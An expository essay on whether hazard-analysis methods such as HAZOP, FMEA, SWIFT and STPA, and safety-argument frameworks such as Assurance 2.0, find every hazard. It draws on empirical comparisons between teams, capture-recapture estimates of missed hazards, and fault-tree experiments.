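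Attempts to automate HAZOP also suggest that applying every guideword to every part of a drawing, which a computer can do easily, is not enough to find every serious hazard. Pasman and Rogers review about twenty years of such attempts in *HAZOP: Our Primary Guide in the Land of Process Risks*. People who checked the output of one system, HAZID, judged only 10 to 30% of its scenarios correct and useful, though developers of other systems reported much better results. Trevor Kletz was impressed by a system from Purdue University in 1997, but he warned that some serious hazards cannot be identified from a drawing and are found only because someone on the team knows about them.

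Repeating a study helps, up to a point. The Chemical Engineer's *How to Assess Hazards* recommends several studies over the life of a project and assumes, for the sake of argument, that each one identifies 95% of the hazardous events. If a second study caught 95% of what the first had missed, only 0.25% would remain. But suppose 2% of the hazards involve equipment missing from the drawing. Every team that relies on that drawing will miss them. Having someone walk round the plant and compare it with the drawing would be more useful than another study.

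For arguments, *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) suggests a countercase, which argues that the top claim is false. A separate team could write it. Bloomfield and Rushby worry that a fully independent countercase might have a completely different structure and so raise doubts that are irrelevant to the original. That is a real drawback, but a different structure is also a good way to find a premise that the original author never wrote down.

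### Categories for everything else

Adding "anything else" makes any list exhaustive. "Fire, flood and anything else" covers every hazard, but it prompts people to think only of fire and flood. The guideword OTHER THAN is a catch-all of this kind, as are "other conditions peculiar to the item" in the military standard for FMEA and Gohar and colleagues' defeater subtype for unknown unknowns.

OTHER THAN is more useful than this suggests, because teams apply it to small parts of a plant. An engineer who considers "something other than cooling water is in this pipe" may well think of air left behind after a repair. "Something else is wrong with the plant" would probably not prompt that thought. In general, a residual category prompts more ideas when it applies to a smaller part of the system.

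The same goes for arguments, as a story from the Second World War shows. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its aircraft. Among the parts examined on damaged aircraft that had returned, the fuselage had the most bullet holes (1.73 per square foot) and the engines the fewest (1.11), which seemed to favour armour on the fuselage. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) uses the story to explain why people writing an argument should separate what the evidence measures from the useful conclusion they draw from it. The counts measured damage, but the Air Force cared about survival. If the argument has a separate step from damage to survival, a reviewer who tries to undercut that step has a fair chance of noticing that all the aircraft in the sample had survived. Most of those hit in the engines had not come back, so the statistician Abraham Wald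 advised putting the armour where there were no bullet holes.

Assurance 2.0 also uses residual categories that don't suggest any specific doubt. If an author can't yet fully justify a step, Bloomfield and Rushby propose adding a claim that reads only "something missing here", or an extra item called "other doubts", without supporting evidence. The unsupported claim stays in the diagram as a reminder that the step is incomplete, whereas a HAZOP team can write "none identified" beside OTHER THAN and move on. For trial calculations of confidence, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving such a claim a value of 1%. Their simplest rule multiplies the confidence in each part, so the conclusion can't score above 1% either, and nobody is likely to overlook the gap.

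### What to imagine and where to look

An engineer who reads MORE FLOW knows to imagine water running through the pipe faster than the designers intended, but a reviewer told to "undercut this inference" knows which inference to examine and still has to work out what could be wrong with it.

Even guidewords leave much unspecified. Wu and Lind ask whether "less flow" means 70% of the usual flow or 20%. A reactor might be safe at 70% but not at 20%, so a team that considers only a slight reduction could fill in the cell and miss the danger. Adding more specific prompts isn't an easy solution, since the York team found that its detailed prompts for software got in the way. But "less flow" still describes a state of the plant, and engineers can refine it by asking how much less.

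Assurance 2.0 has a question that brings defeaters closer to this: how likely would we be to see this evidence if the claim were false? The mathematician I. J. Good, who worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing during the war, turned the comparison into a measure of the weight of evidence. With E for the evidence and C for the claim, it is

weight = log [ P(E if C is true) / P(E if C is false) ]

If the evidence is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the evidence has zero weight, however impressive it looks. Bloomfield and Rushby apply this idea to a report that a system "passed N tests". An unreliable system would also pass N tests eventually if failures along the way didn't count. They therefore restate the evidence as N successes in a row with no other failures, which an unreliable system is much less likely to achieve.

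A reviewer can use this question without numbers. For the drone, the reviewer can imagine that the battery is nearly empty but the monitor still shows 90%, and ask how that could have happened. An uncalibrated monitor and a reading from a different battery both come to mind quickly. For the next step in the argument, the reviewer can imagine that the battery really was 90% charged but the drone still ran out of power. These are still undermining and undercutting, but the reviewer now has a situation to explain, as a HAZOP team does with MORE FLOW.

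### Counting the prompts

Four parameters and seven guidewords give 28 cells per node, so a plant with twenty nodes has 560 cells. At Primatech's rate, a team could finish them in 40 to 80 hours.

Each cell describes only one deviation, though, and accidents can involve several. Pasman and Rogers describe a risk model of a reactor that broke down toxic residue from methomyl production. In the model, high pressure was one of the most dangerous conditions, and high pressure together with a high liquid level was worse still. A HAZOP worksheet would have separate entries for "more pressure" and "more level", and neither would prompt the team to consider both at once.

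There are 560 × 559 ÷ 2 = 156,520 pairs among 560 deviations, and considering each pair for one minute would take about 2,600 hours. Pasman and Rogers say that teams should meet for only half a day at a time because brainstorming is tiring, so the work would fill about 650 four-hour mornings. Removing meaningless cells would still leave too many pairs. In the T2 cooling-water table, 13 of the 28 cells for the seven standard guidewords were meaningless. If every node were like that one, 300 cells would remain, with 44,850 pairs. Considering the original deviations three at a time would give about 29 million combinations.

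Most combinations of deviations are of no interest, such as a slightly warm pipe at one end of the plant and a slightly dirty one at the other. Experienced engineers can pick out the few that matter, but then the search again depends on who is on the team, which ICI had hoped to avoid.

An argument can have far fewer cells. The drone's author might write:

- Evidence 1: the monitor showed 90% at take-off.
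- Evidence 2: on ten test flights over this route, the drone never used more than 70% of its battery's capacity.
- Claim 1: the battery was 90% charged at take-off.
- Claim 2: this flight will use at most 70% of the battery's capacity.
- Claim 3: the battery charge is sufficient to complete the flight.

One inference leads from the monitor to claim 1, another from the test flights to claim 2, and a third from these two claims to claim 3. The three claims, three inferences and two items of evidence give eight prompts, and a reviewer could respond to them all in ten minutes. But the number of good answers is unlimited. The inference from the test flights to this flight could fail because of a headwind, a cold day, a heavier camera, an ageing battery or a detour round a closed landing site. The causes of "no flow" are open-ended too, but a HAZOP team has at least recorded the deviation. An auditor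 who sees a response to all eight prompts learns very little about how good the search was.

Doubts that are harmless separately can also cause a failure together. Suppose the drone's battery monitor reads 90% and the flight normally uses 70%. If the monitor reads ten points too high, the real charge of 80% is still enough. If the monitor is right but a headwind raises the drone's use to 85%, the battery still has enough charge. A reviewer could reasonably dismiss each doubt, but if both are true, the drone needs 85%, has only 80% and comes down early.

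Assurance 2.0 deals with part of this problem. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that minor doubts may add up to a serious risk. For one kind of doubt, they say that ten might be acceptable but a hundred would not. A limit on the total doesn't reveal two doubts that are dangerous only together, so someone still has to compare them.

### Would a system approach be complete?

Cameron and colleagues deny that HAZOP and FMEA guarantee completeness, and hold that "only a system approach can provide completeness" on plant, people and procedures. In their view, the older methods are limited by human imagination, do not easily cover the different ways people operate a plant, and take a lot of repetitive work.

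Pasman and Rogers, two of Cameron's co-authors, describe two such methods. One is STPA, which applies its four questions to every control loop in a system. That system can extend from the shop floor to the company's board and even to the government. They accept that STPA can in principle find every loss of control and that it works well from the top down. But they say analysts who start from the bottom easily get lost in the details, and that software to help them was still lacking.

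The other method, Blended Hazid, combines HAZOP's failures of function with FMEA's failures of components. Analysts record these failures in triplets of cause, deviation and effect. For example, a pump's motor burns out, the cooling water stops and the reactor overheats. A single plant yields thousands of triplets. A computer can join them into longer chains and trace a problem back to its possible causes, which no team could do by reading through worksheets.

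A wider model would have helped in several of the cases that Wu and Lind list. If analysts had been required to include procedures, they would have had a prompt to examine start-up at Texas City. They would also have had to consider human error, which the analysts at Texas City, Formosa and the oleum plant ignored when they judged the safeguards. But a model of procedures depends on how well the analyst knows what operators really do, and an analyst using STPA gets no prompts about a controller missing from the diagram, just as an analyst working from a drawing gets none about a missing pipe.

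A bigger model also has more combinations. If including people and procedures doubled the number of cells from 560 to 1,120, the number of pairs would roughly quadruple, to 626,640. A computer can list them all, but somebody has to decide which are dangerous.

Cameron and colleagues are right about HAZOP and FMEA, but a system approach can't provide completeness in the sense of full yield. It makes the categories exhaustive for a larger model, which is useful. Pasman and Rogers themselves call it crucial to keep monitoring a plant after the study and to learn from near misses, to find scenarios the study overlooked. They count this monitoring as part of the system approach, so the approach as they define it finds some scenarios only after something has nearly gone wrong.

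### Stating completeness as a claim

Since no method guarantees completeness, an author can at least say openly that the argument depends on it. Assurance 2.0 requires this through sideclaims, which state the conditions under which a step in the argument works. Take Hawkins's insulin pump, whose hazard log had three entries. The argument has a claim for each hazard (S₁, S₂ and S₃), a conclusion C that the pump is safe, and a sideclaim W that these are all the hazards. The step is then

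if W and S₁ and S₂ and S₃, then C

Without W, the three claims support the conclusion but don't establish it. In this case W was false, because the log left out allergic reactions.

When an author divides an argument by hazard, Bloomfield and Rushby require W to be the claim that the author has identified all the hazards and considered them both individually and in combination. Considering the parts one by one may not be enough even for a tiny system. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of a system with two subsystems, either of which can keep it safe. The author has to cover the cases where only the first works, where only the second works, and where both work, because the two might interfere with each other. With ten such subsystems, there would be 1,023 cases in which at least one works.

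Writing W down is useful mainly because it gives reviewers a specific claim to challenge. A reviewer who thinks the list is too short can attach a doubt to W without naming the missing hazard. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of a newly installed electric light. The argument's author claims that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all in order, and the sideclaim is that there is nothing else to consider. A reviewer doubts the sideclaim, and someone investigates. They find that the list includes every part, but that any of the three could work today and fail soon afterwards. The author had divided the light into parts but had not considered how long they would last. Checking the same three parts again, however carefully, might never have revealed this.

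Writing W down can also show how much of the doubt concerns completeness. Suppose an author is 99% confident of having dealt with each of the three hazards and 90% confident that there are no others. Multiplying these gives 0.99³ × 0.9, or about 87%, and most of the remaining 13% is doubt about W. But if the author deletes one hazard from the list and changes nothing else, the result rises to 88%. Bloomfield and Rushby noticed this and replied that the shorter argument would no longer be deductive, so the author would have to revise it. This answer works for a deleted hazard, but an author who never thought of the hazard won't know that confidence in W should be lower. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend simple multiplication for general use. Their *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2026) replaces it with a method that accounts for how the claims in a step depend on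 one another.

What evidence could support W is much less clear. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that evidence of a well-accepted method of hazard analysis, diligently performed, might be enough. By their own test for evidence, this looks weak. A diligent team will produce a full and careful set of worksheets whether it has found every hazard or missed one. The evidence is therefore almost as likely if W is false as if it is true, and its weight is close to zero unless someone also knows how often such teams miss hazards. A HAZOP also considers deviations mostly one at a time, so it gives little support to the part of W about combinations.

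An author can instead mark W as an assumption, which the Assurance 2.0 software treats as true. This makes it easy to avoid arguing for W, although the author is supposed to justify the assumption and readers can at least see it.

HAZOP teams could adopt the practice with little extra work. A study could begin with a few signed statements, such as "this drawing shows every pipe", "we have considered every operating mode" and "these are all the parameters that matter for this reactor". An inspector with the drawing could check the statement about pipes in a day or two. The statement about parameters would be harder to sign, and an engineer who was unsure of it might ask a chemist.

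## What teams using these methods find and miss

A full set of worksheets is good evidence that a team found the hazards only if similar teams rarely miss any. HAZOP has become almost universally accepted in the process industry (Taylor, *Automated HAZOP revisited*, 2017), but fairly few researchers have measured what HAZOP, FMEA or SWIFT teams find.

To find out what a team missed, researchers compare its list with another team's or with reports of things that went wrong. Either comparison can show that the team missed something, but not that its list is complete.

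### Two workshops at one clinic

Pharmacists in north London run clinics for patients who take warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. They test each patient's blood regularly and adjust the dose. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) held two workshops on this service in one day for *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*. One team used SWIFT, in which a facilitator asks "what if" questions about each step, and the other used a version of FMEA adapted for healthcare.

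The researchers made the teams as similar as they could. Each had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, none of whom had used such methods before. The same two facilitators led both workshops, and both teams worked from the same diagram of the clinic's tasks. But the SWIFT session lasted two hours and the FMEA session six, including half an hour for lunch.

| | SWIFT team | FMEA team |
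|---|---|---|
| Risks listed | 61 | 72 |
| Also on the other team's list | 17 | 16 |
| Partly on the other team's list | 11 | 14 |
| Not on the other team's list | 33 | 42 |

The match counts differ slightly because one team sometimes split a risk that the other had listed as one. More than half of the risks on each list had no counterpart on the other, even counting partial matches.

The teams agreed most about the blood test, where each listed five risks and four of them matched. They agreed least about scheduling appointments, where the SWIFT team listed five risks, the FMEA team 13, and none fully matched. Perhaps scheduling can go wrong in many more ways than a blood test can.

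Each team missed, at least in part, risks that the other considered serious. The FMEA team gave 12 risks its highest rating and marked them for further analysis. None of these had a full match on the SWIFT list, and seven, including recording the wrong dose, had no match at all. The SWIFT team considered three risks the most important. The FMEA team had listed two of them without rating them as high risks, and had only narrower versions of the third, a failure or delay in referring a patient to the service.

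The FMEA team missed 33 of the risks that the SWIFT team found, even though it had four more hours, so a shortage of time can't explain those misses. The SWIFT team might well have found more with the same amount of time. The methods may draw attention to different things, or the people on the two teams may have noticed different things. With only one team per method, we can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the people. Potts and colleagues point out that structured methods are supposed to make the choice of people matter less.

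Both teams also missed things that the clinic already knew. Earlier incident investigations had identified communication with other health services, especially family doctors, as a key problem, but it was largely absent from both lists. The diagram covered only tasks under the clinic's direct control, so neither team had a step at which to raise it. Neither team mentioned hygiene or needle injuries, although the pharmacists take blood. Both also left out the possibility that the electronic record might disagree with the paper record patients carry.

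The FMEA team discussed whether patients understand their treatment but "parked" the subject because it did not fit the structure of the exercise. On this subject, the final list contains only a narrower risk, that staff may not make sure a patient understands a new dose. In *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, Taylor says analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which remain uninvestigated, a more modest standard than finding everything. A list of parked subjects would have helped the FMEA team meet that standard.

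Nine of the ten participants thought their workshop had identified the most serious hazards, and nine said it needed more time. Their confidence is understandable, since neither group could see the other's list.

### The doses nobody gave

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, compared FMEA findings with incident reports. Two teams, at two teaching hospitals in the same English health service trust, had each used FMEA to analyse how staff prescribe, give and monitor vancomycin and gentamicin, antibiotics that can harm patients if the level in the blood gets too high. Each team listed 50 possible failures. Only 17 were on both lists, about a fifth of the 83 different failures the teams found between them.

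The teams seem to have understood the process well enough. A researcher spent two weeks following pharmacists on the wards and also watched nurses prepare and give the drugs. The main steps she recorded matched those the teams had drawn. The disagreement arose when the teams tried to imagine how those steps could fail.

The trust's database held 52 incident reports about the two drugs over three years, of which 22 fell within the scope of the analyses. Thirteen of these incidents were of types that the teams had listed. The other nine were of types that neither team had listed. Seven were omitted doses, the failure that staff reported most often, and two were prescriptions for the wrong route, for example by mouth instead of into a vein.

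The guideword NO, applied to "dose", gives "no dose". The condition "failure to operate when required", from the military standard for FMEA, also points to a missed dose, as does "omission" in the York group's list for software. The hospital teams' instructions were to identify possible failures, but included no fixed set of prompts. One possible reason for the gap is that people asked to imagine a mistake tend to think of someone doing something wrong rather than someone failing to give a dose.

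This is the best evidence in these studies that a short closed list could have helped. But a team given the guideword NO could also have recorded a missing prescription in the cell and moved on.

Shebl and colleagues also tried to have outsiders check the findings. They approached 56 healthcare professionals who had turned down places on the teams, and three replied. One of them pointed out that the teams had missed important failures, such as not checking for allergies and not recording the patient's weight and age.

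Thirteen out of 22 is 59%, but with so few incidents, the true share that an FMEA finds could easily be 40% or 75%. Incident reports are also a poor sample of what goes wrong. *Prospective methods for identifying perioperative risk-assessment methods for patient safety* (Heideveld-Chevalking, Calsbeek and colleagues, 2019) describes a study of 211 operations in which trained observers noted 65 departures from normal practice per 100 operations. Staff reported seven per 100 on handwritten cards and only one per 100 through the electronic system. Omitted doses may be prominent in a database partly because the next nurse can see the empty box they leave on the patient's chart.

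### Two teams that mostly agreed

Pharmacists at a teaching hospital in Colombo, Sri Lanka, did much better. In *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety* (Anjalee, Rutter and Samaranayake, 2021), two teams analysed how the pharmacy dispenses medicines to outpatients. One team listed 48 failure modes and the other 42. Anjalee and colleagues state that 69 of these 90 were common to both teams, but this counts each shared failure mode at least twice. Their table merges the two lists into 42 different failure modes, and both teams found 24 of them (57%).

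That is still far more agreement than in the English hospitals. Both Colombo teams even listed an omission, a pharmacist leaving a medicine out of a long prescription. But the Colombo teams had advantages. Everyone worked in the same department and had attended a workshop on medication safety five months earlier. Each team met for ten hours in total, and the process they studied was narrower than prescribing, giving and monitoring a drug.

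The same researcher also facilitated every meeting of both teams, and a facilitator who has heard one team's ideas can unintentionally steer the other towards them. Potts and colleagues had the same problem, and noted that any such influence would have made their two lists more similar. Their lists still differed, whereas the Colombo lists agreed, so it is harder to know how much of the Colombo agreement came from the pharmacists.

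### HAZOP in process plants

The most direct tests of HAZOP come from Finland. For his 1985 dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, Jouko Suokas had analysts study the same object separately and compared their findings with those of other methods and with accident records. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) gives some of his figures. HAZOP identified 89% of the hazards within its intended scope that any method in the experiment had found, but only 71% of the hazards in accident reports.

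A method can therefore find hazards well within its scope even though some accidents start outside that scope. The 71% matters more to the people working in a plant, although accident reports don't reveal every hazard either.

Analysts also differed in what they found. They identified all the same hazards in only one of three HAZOP experiments, and agreement fell as low as 50% for deviations and for permanent features of the plant that contribute to accidents. In one of Suokas's studies, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards. Suokas thought a main reason for the omissions was that HAZOP is more like a heuristic than an algorithm. Analysts use it to decide where to direct their judgement, but two people can follow it faithfully and record different findings.

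Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected 51 incident descriptions from seven Finnish process plants and 18 from a data bank. For each incident, they judged which contributing factors HAZOP, FMEA and two other methods would have identified if applied to the whole plant.

| Where the contributing factor lay | Share the methods would have identified |
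|---|---|
| Physical equipment | 66% |
| Human actions | 49% |
| Management and information | 33% |
| All factors | 55% |

Maintenance errors, design errors and operators misreading the state of the process were the hardest to identify. Nobody carried out the analyses, so the figures depend on what Suokas and Pyy believed a team would have thought of. They may have overestimated this because they had just read how the accidents happened. The gap between equipment and management problems is still large enough to take seriously. It also fits how teams work, since a team that goes through a drawing pipe by pipe will spend most of its time on equipment.

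Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that leads HAZOPs, reports much better results from experiments at several sites, in which two equally expert teams analysed the same unit. Their findings overlapped by 80%, and each team missed only 5% of the major accident scenarios that the other had found. The consultancy has an interest in the result and does not say how many sites there were or which scenarios the teams missed. But both results could be right, because its teams had experienced leaders, accurate drawings and people who ran the unit, while Potts's pharmacists were new to the method and short of time.

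The consultancy's 5% figure depends on teams analysing start-up, shutdown and maintenance separately, because 70 to 80% of major accidents happen outside normal running. Most teams apparently don't do this, as the consultancy has found the gap in more than 80% of the thousands of HAZOPs it has audited. By its own account, then, the figure describes what a HAZOP can achieve and is little guide to the usual study.

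Repeating a study gives people further chances to fill such gaps. Taylor, Hansen and colleagues (1982), in *Risk analysis of a distillation unit*, describe an analysis they carried out at several stages as a company designed, built and ran the unit. *Assessing the completeness of safeguard identification in hazards and operability (HAZOP) studies* (2025) found that oil and gas companies in Indonesia got better at identifying safeguards as they revalidated their HAZOPs. Safeguards are easier to identify than hazards because they already exist and people can inspect them.

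### Seven teams and one ammonia store

The European benchmark exercise ASSURANCE ran from 1998 to 2001. Seven teams from several countries analysed the same ammonia store, which had one refrigerated tank holding up to 15,000 tonnes and ten pressurised tanks. They received the same documents, visited the site together, and agreed on common assumptions where information was missing. In an earlier exercise with 11 teams, the final results had differed greatly, but nobody had been able to trace the causes (Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou, 2000, *ASSURANCE*).

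The ASSURANCE teams chose their own methods for finding hazards. Some used HAZOP or SWIFT, some worked down from a possible accident to its causes, and others relied on national checklists based on past accidents. This made the exercise realistic, but it also means a difference between two teams' results could come from the methods or from the people.

*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports, as its main finding about this stage, that teams which ranked scenarios by both probability and consequences could reach completely different conclusions from teams which looked at consequences alone. The teams that used probabilities agreed fairly well on the order, even though their estimates of how often each accident would happen were far apart.

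This matters for yield because teams usually study only the top of the list in detail. A hazard that a team ranks near the bottom may get no more attention than one it never found. The detailed comparisons of the seven analyses were confidential, so outsiders cannot check the lists.

### FMEA and STPA on the same treatment

STPA's supporters expect it to find hazards that FMEA misses. Radiation therapy is a good place to test this because hospitals have used both methods. One of the 62 analyses that Hindmarsh and colleagues reviewed in 2025 applied both to radiosurgery, which aims narrow beams of radiation at a small target such as a brain tumour. The FMEA produced 132 failure modes. The STPA produced 83 unsafe control actions and 472 scenarios that could cause them.

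STPA and FMEA can count the same problem differently, so these totals don't show that STPA found more. "The wrong dose reaches the patient" might be one failure mode in an FMEA and the outcome of twenty scenarios in an STPA. To compare the methods, someone would have to work out which entries in the lists describe the same problem, as Potts and colleagues did.

Even totals from the same method are hard to compare. In the radiosurgery studies in the review, teams using FMEA listed between 99 and 409 failure modes. The hospitals' procedures differed, but probably not by a factor of four, so much of the range must come from how finely the teams divided the process. Hindmarsh and colleagues had hoped to compare findings across studies but gave up because so few of them overlapped. They say that FMEA and STPA concentrate on different aspects of risk and can reveal different causes. That is a good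 reason to use both, but it doesn't show how much either one misses.

Many hospitals struggle to find time for even one method. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, Färlin-Helin, Narsakka and colleagues (2026) introduced FMEA to a children's department at a Finnish university hospital. Staff proposed 19 subjects and completed eight analyses. They dropped seven of the others because participants had no time. The completed analyses took two to four hours each and produced 59 failure modes, or about seven per process, which the researchers acknowledge is low. When sessions are short, teams may also find mainly the obvious failures. *A group-based hands-on seminar for teaching failure mode and effects analysis*, which describes a training exercise for radiotherapy staff, says the groups concentrated on common, routine failures because they had limited time for discussion.

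### Estimating what both teams missed

If two teams have searched the same system, the overlap between their lists can be used to estimate how many hazards neither found. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, tag and release them, and later make a second catch. If half of the second catch have tags, the first catch was probably about half the fish in the lake.

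Let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of hazards on the two lists, m the number on both, and N the unknown total. If the first team was no more likely to find the second team's hazards than any others, it should have found about the same share of the second team's list as of the total:

m / n₂ = n₁ / N, and therefore N = n₁ × n₂ / m

At the warfarin clinic, one team listed 61 risks and the other 72. Assuming 30 risks were on both lists, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate of the total is 61 × 72 ÷ 30, or about 146. The teams would have listed 61 + 72 − 30 = 103 different risks between them, so about 43 would be on neither list.

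An overlap of 30 is generous, because it counts every risk on the FMEA list that had even a partial match. With only the 16 full matches, the estimate rises to about 275 risks, and neither team would have found about 158 of them. Potts and colleagues counted each partial match as half, used a version of the formula that corrects for small samples, and got 190. The estimate therefore depends heavily on what counts as the same risk. When two of the researchers first compared the lists independently, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

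The UK Ministry of Defence had an unusually good opportunity to use the formula when two contractors competed to supply the same equipment. Both worked from the same requirements and safety standard, used HAZOP along with checklists and experience, and spent similar amounts of time. Caseley and colleagues report that independent safety auditors compared the contractors' hazard logs twice.

| | Halfway through | At the end |
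|---|---|---|
| Contractor 1 | 45 hazards | 40 hazards |
| Contractor 2 | 33 hazards | 41 hazards |
| In both logs | 22 | 35 |
| Estimated total | 67.5 | 47 |
| Share of the total found by contractor 1 | 67% | 85% |
| Share of the total found by contractor 2 | 49% | 88% |

Caseley and colleagues found this very encouraging, and the two searches do seem to converge, although the two logs already contained 56 different hazards halfway through, more than the final estimate of the total. Some hazards may have disappeared as the designs changed, or the contractors may have merged entries. A different auditor also made the final comparison, without seeing the earlier results, and may have been more willing to count two entries as the same.

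### Why the estimate is often too low

The formula assumes that the two searches are independent and that all hazards are equally easy to find, but some real hazards are much easier to find than others. Suppose a plant has 100 obvious hazards, each of which a team has a 60% chance of finding, and 100 obscure ones, each with a 10% chance. Each team will find about 70 hazards, with about 37 on both lists (36 obvious and one obscure). The formula then gives a total of 70 × 70 ÷ 37, or about 132, instead of 200. Together the teams will have found about 103 hazards, so the estimate implies that they missed about 29, when they actually missed about 97.

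The estimate leaves out any hazard that neither team could have found. The clinic's problems in communicating with family doctors were outside the diagram both teams used, so the estimate of 190 doesn't include them. Two teams with the same training, drawing or facilitator are likely to miss the same hazards, which increases the overlap between their lists and makes the search look more complete than it is. In Colombo, the merged lists give an estimate of about 45 failures, only three more than the teams found. That estimate is probably too low, because one person facilitated all the meetings.

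Caseley and colleagues give an extreme case. If one team finds 30 hazards and the other finds 20, all of them among the 30, the formula gives a total of 30 and a perfect score for the first team. The first team may have found everything, or the second team may have searched hastily and found only the easy hazards.

The estimate can also be too high if the methods tend to find different kinds of hazards. Suppose that 100 hazards come from broken parts and 100 from bad control decisions. An FMEA might find 60 of the first group and 10 of the second, while an STPA finds 10 of the first and 60 of the second. If each method finds a random selection within each group, the lists will share about 12 hazards, and the estimate will be 70 × 70 ÷ 12, or about 408, twice the true total. Using different methods is a sensible way to search, but it makes the formula less reliable.

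### Hazards that people can split or merge

Hazards have no natural unit, so two teams can count the same problem differently. One of the Ministry of Defence's two contractors listed "human error", while the other listed a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate technical manuals. At the warfarin clinic, the SWIFT team listed a patient being unaware of an invitation as one risk, while the FMEA team split it into two according to who had sent the invitation.

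Such choices can change the estimate even when the plant and the teams' findings stay the same. Suppose two teams list ten hazards each and share five. The formula gives a total of 20. If each team splits each of the five hazards that only it found into two, both lists grow to 15 but the overlap stays at five, so the estimate rises to 45. If the teams instead split only the five shared hazards, both lists again grow to 15, but the overlap grows to ten and the estimate is 22.5.

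A doubt about a safety argument is at least as easy to split into several as a hazard is, so scores in eliminative argumentation depend on how the argument's writer lists the doubts. If two reviewers each list their doubts about a drone, they can't use the overlap between their lists to estimate how many doubts both missed unless they first agree on whether "bad weather" is one doubt or six.

Comparing lists is still useful. The hazards that appear on only one list are more valuable than the estimate, because people can check each of them. One of the Ministry's contractors had listed excessive vibration but missed inadequate ventilation, and the other had done the reverse. Caseley and colleagues thought both hazards looked obvious. At the end of the competition, the Ministry told the winning contractor about some of the hazards that seemed to be missing from its log.

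## Whether lists widen or narrow the search

A team with only one list has to judge for itself how much is missing from it, and the list may make that harder. People who start with a neat diagram of causes may assume it is nearly complete, which they would not assume of a blank page. If so, a prompt list could lead people to miss some hazards even while it reminds them of others.

### The car that would not start

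The classic evidence for this comes from a psychology experiment in *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012). Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree, a diagram that breaks a failure down into its possible causes, for a car that would not start. Six branches each named a kind of cause, and a seventh covered all other problems. Participants imagined 100 such failures and estimated how many belonged to each branch. Other participants did the same with a tree that lacked three of the named branches, and nobody told them that anything was missing.

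| Branch | Full tree | Three branches removed |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26% | 43% |
| Fuel system | 19% | 31% |
| Engine | 8% | 12% |
| Starting system | 20% | not shown |
| Ignition system | 14% | not shown |
| Mischief | 5% | not shown |
| All other problems | 8% | 14% |

People who saw the full tree attributed 39% of the failures to the three branches missing from the second group's tree, and 8% to "all other problems". If the second group had noticed the gap, they should have attributed about 47% to "all other problems", but their average was 14%. A third group, whose tree lacked the battery, fuel and engine branches, should have attributed about 61% to that category but attributed 23%.

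Professional mechanics did better, but when they saw a tree with three branches missing, they still increased the "other" category by only about half as much as they should have.

People assigned most of the missing share to the remaining branches. The battery's share rose from 26% to 43%, although nothing about cars had changed. An incomplete list can therefore mislead people about the hazards it includes as well as those it omits. A team that trusted these estimates would spend too much of its budget on batteries.

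Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people gave a branch more weight when it was presented as two branches, while extra detail within the branches made little difference. So an analyst who lists "inadequate training" and "inadequate manuals" instead of "human error" may change how seriously readers take the problem, as well as how many hazards an auditor counts.

The main result has at least three possible explanations. The causes on the page may come to mind so easily that people overlook the others, which psychologists call availability. The categories may be ambiguous, so that someone who sees no branch for the starting system files a loose starter cable under "battery". Or people may reasonably trust whoever drew the tree to have included the main causes. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* reports an experiment that tried to separate these explanations. The experimenters varied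 how credible the story behind the tree was, recorded which causes people could think of, and examined how they sorted causes into categories. Availability was a broad problem, and ambiguity added to it wherever the tree's designer could not remove it. People had clear expectations about what a credible tree looks like, but these explained none of the effect.

Designers of prompt lists can reduce ambiguity with better wording and might reduce misplaced trust with a warning, but neither makes users think of a cause they have missed.

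The original experiment is limited, though, because participants only estimated percentages and were not asked to search for missing branches. A mechanic asked what the tree had left out would presumably have said "the ignition" within seconds. The result applies most directly to judgments of completeness, such as an author's claim that a hazard log contains all the hazards. It suggests that authors will be too confident in that claim, and that they should try to name the missing items before they estimate how many there are.

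### Checklists in software inspection

Software engineers have tested lists in real searches, using documents with known faults. In *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections* (1995), Porter, Votta and Basili had 48 graduate students, in teams of three, look for faults in the written requirements for two systems, one of them a car's cruise control. Some reviewers read however they liked, some used a general checklist, and others followed a "scenario", a set of questions about one class of fault, such as missing functions. Each member of a scenario team had a different scenario.

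The reviewers with checklists found no more faults than those who read freely, while the teams with scenarios found roughly a third more. The scenario reviewers were better at finding the faults their questions covered and no worse at finding the rest, although a scenario could easily have narrowed their attention to one class of fault.

Prompts may not always narrow a search, at least when several people share the work. A checklist gives all reviewers the same prompts, so they may all look in the same places. Scenarios give each reviewer a different responsibility and require more active work than ticking an item.

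Porter and Votta later repeated the experiment with professional developers and got similar results, but Fusaro, Lanubile and Visaggio (1997) repeated it independently and found no evidence that scenarios worked better. Assigning different questions to different people still looks like a precaution that takes little effort, though I would not count on finding a third more faults.

### Rigid method and lateral thinking

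HAZOP leaders have long complained, as Crawley and Primatech do, about teams that recite guidewords. Feltoe (2013), who has led HAZOPs in New Zealand, offers an explanation in *HAZOP failure*. Feltoe sees a HAZOP as a paradox because the team follows a rigid procedure but needs lateral thinking to get anything out of it. Tired people can keep following the procedure long after they have stopped thinking, and the first sign is that they stop responding to the leader's questions.

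Feltoe says that a good leader needs the stamina to give the last guideword "the same loving care and attention as the first". Feltoe recommends starting at 8 a.m. and finishing at 3 p.m., taking a break after the first hour and a half and then every hour, and spreading a five-day study over a weekend if possible. Feltoe also encourages jokes, because a silly remark may start someone thinking in a new direction.

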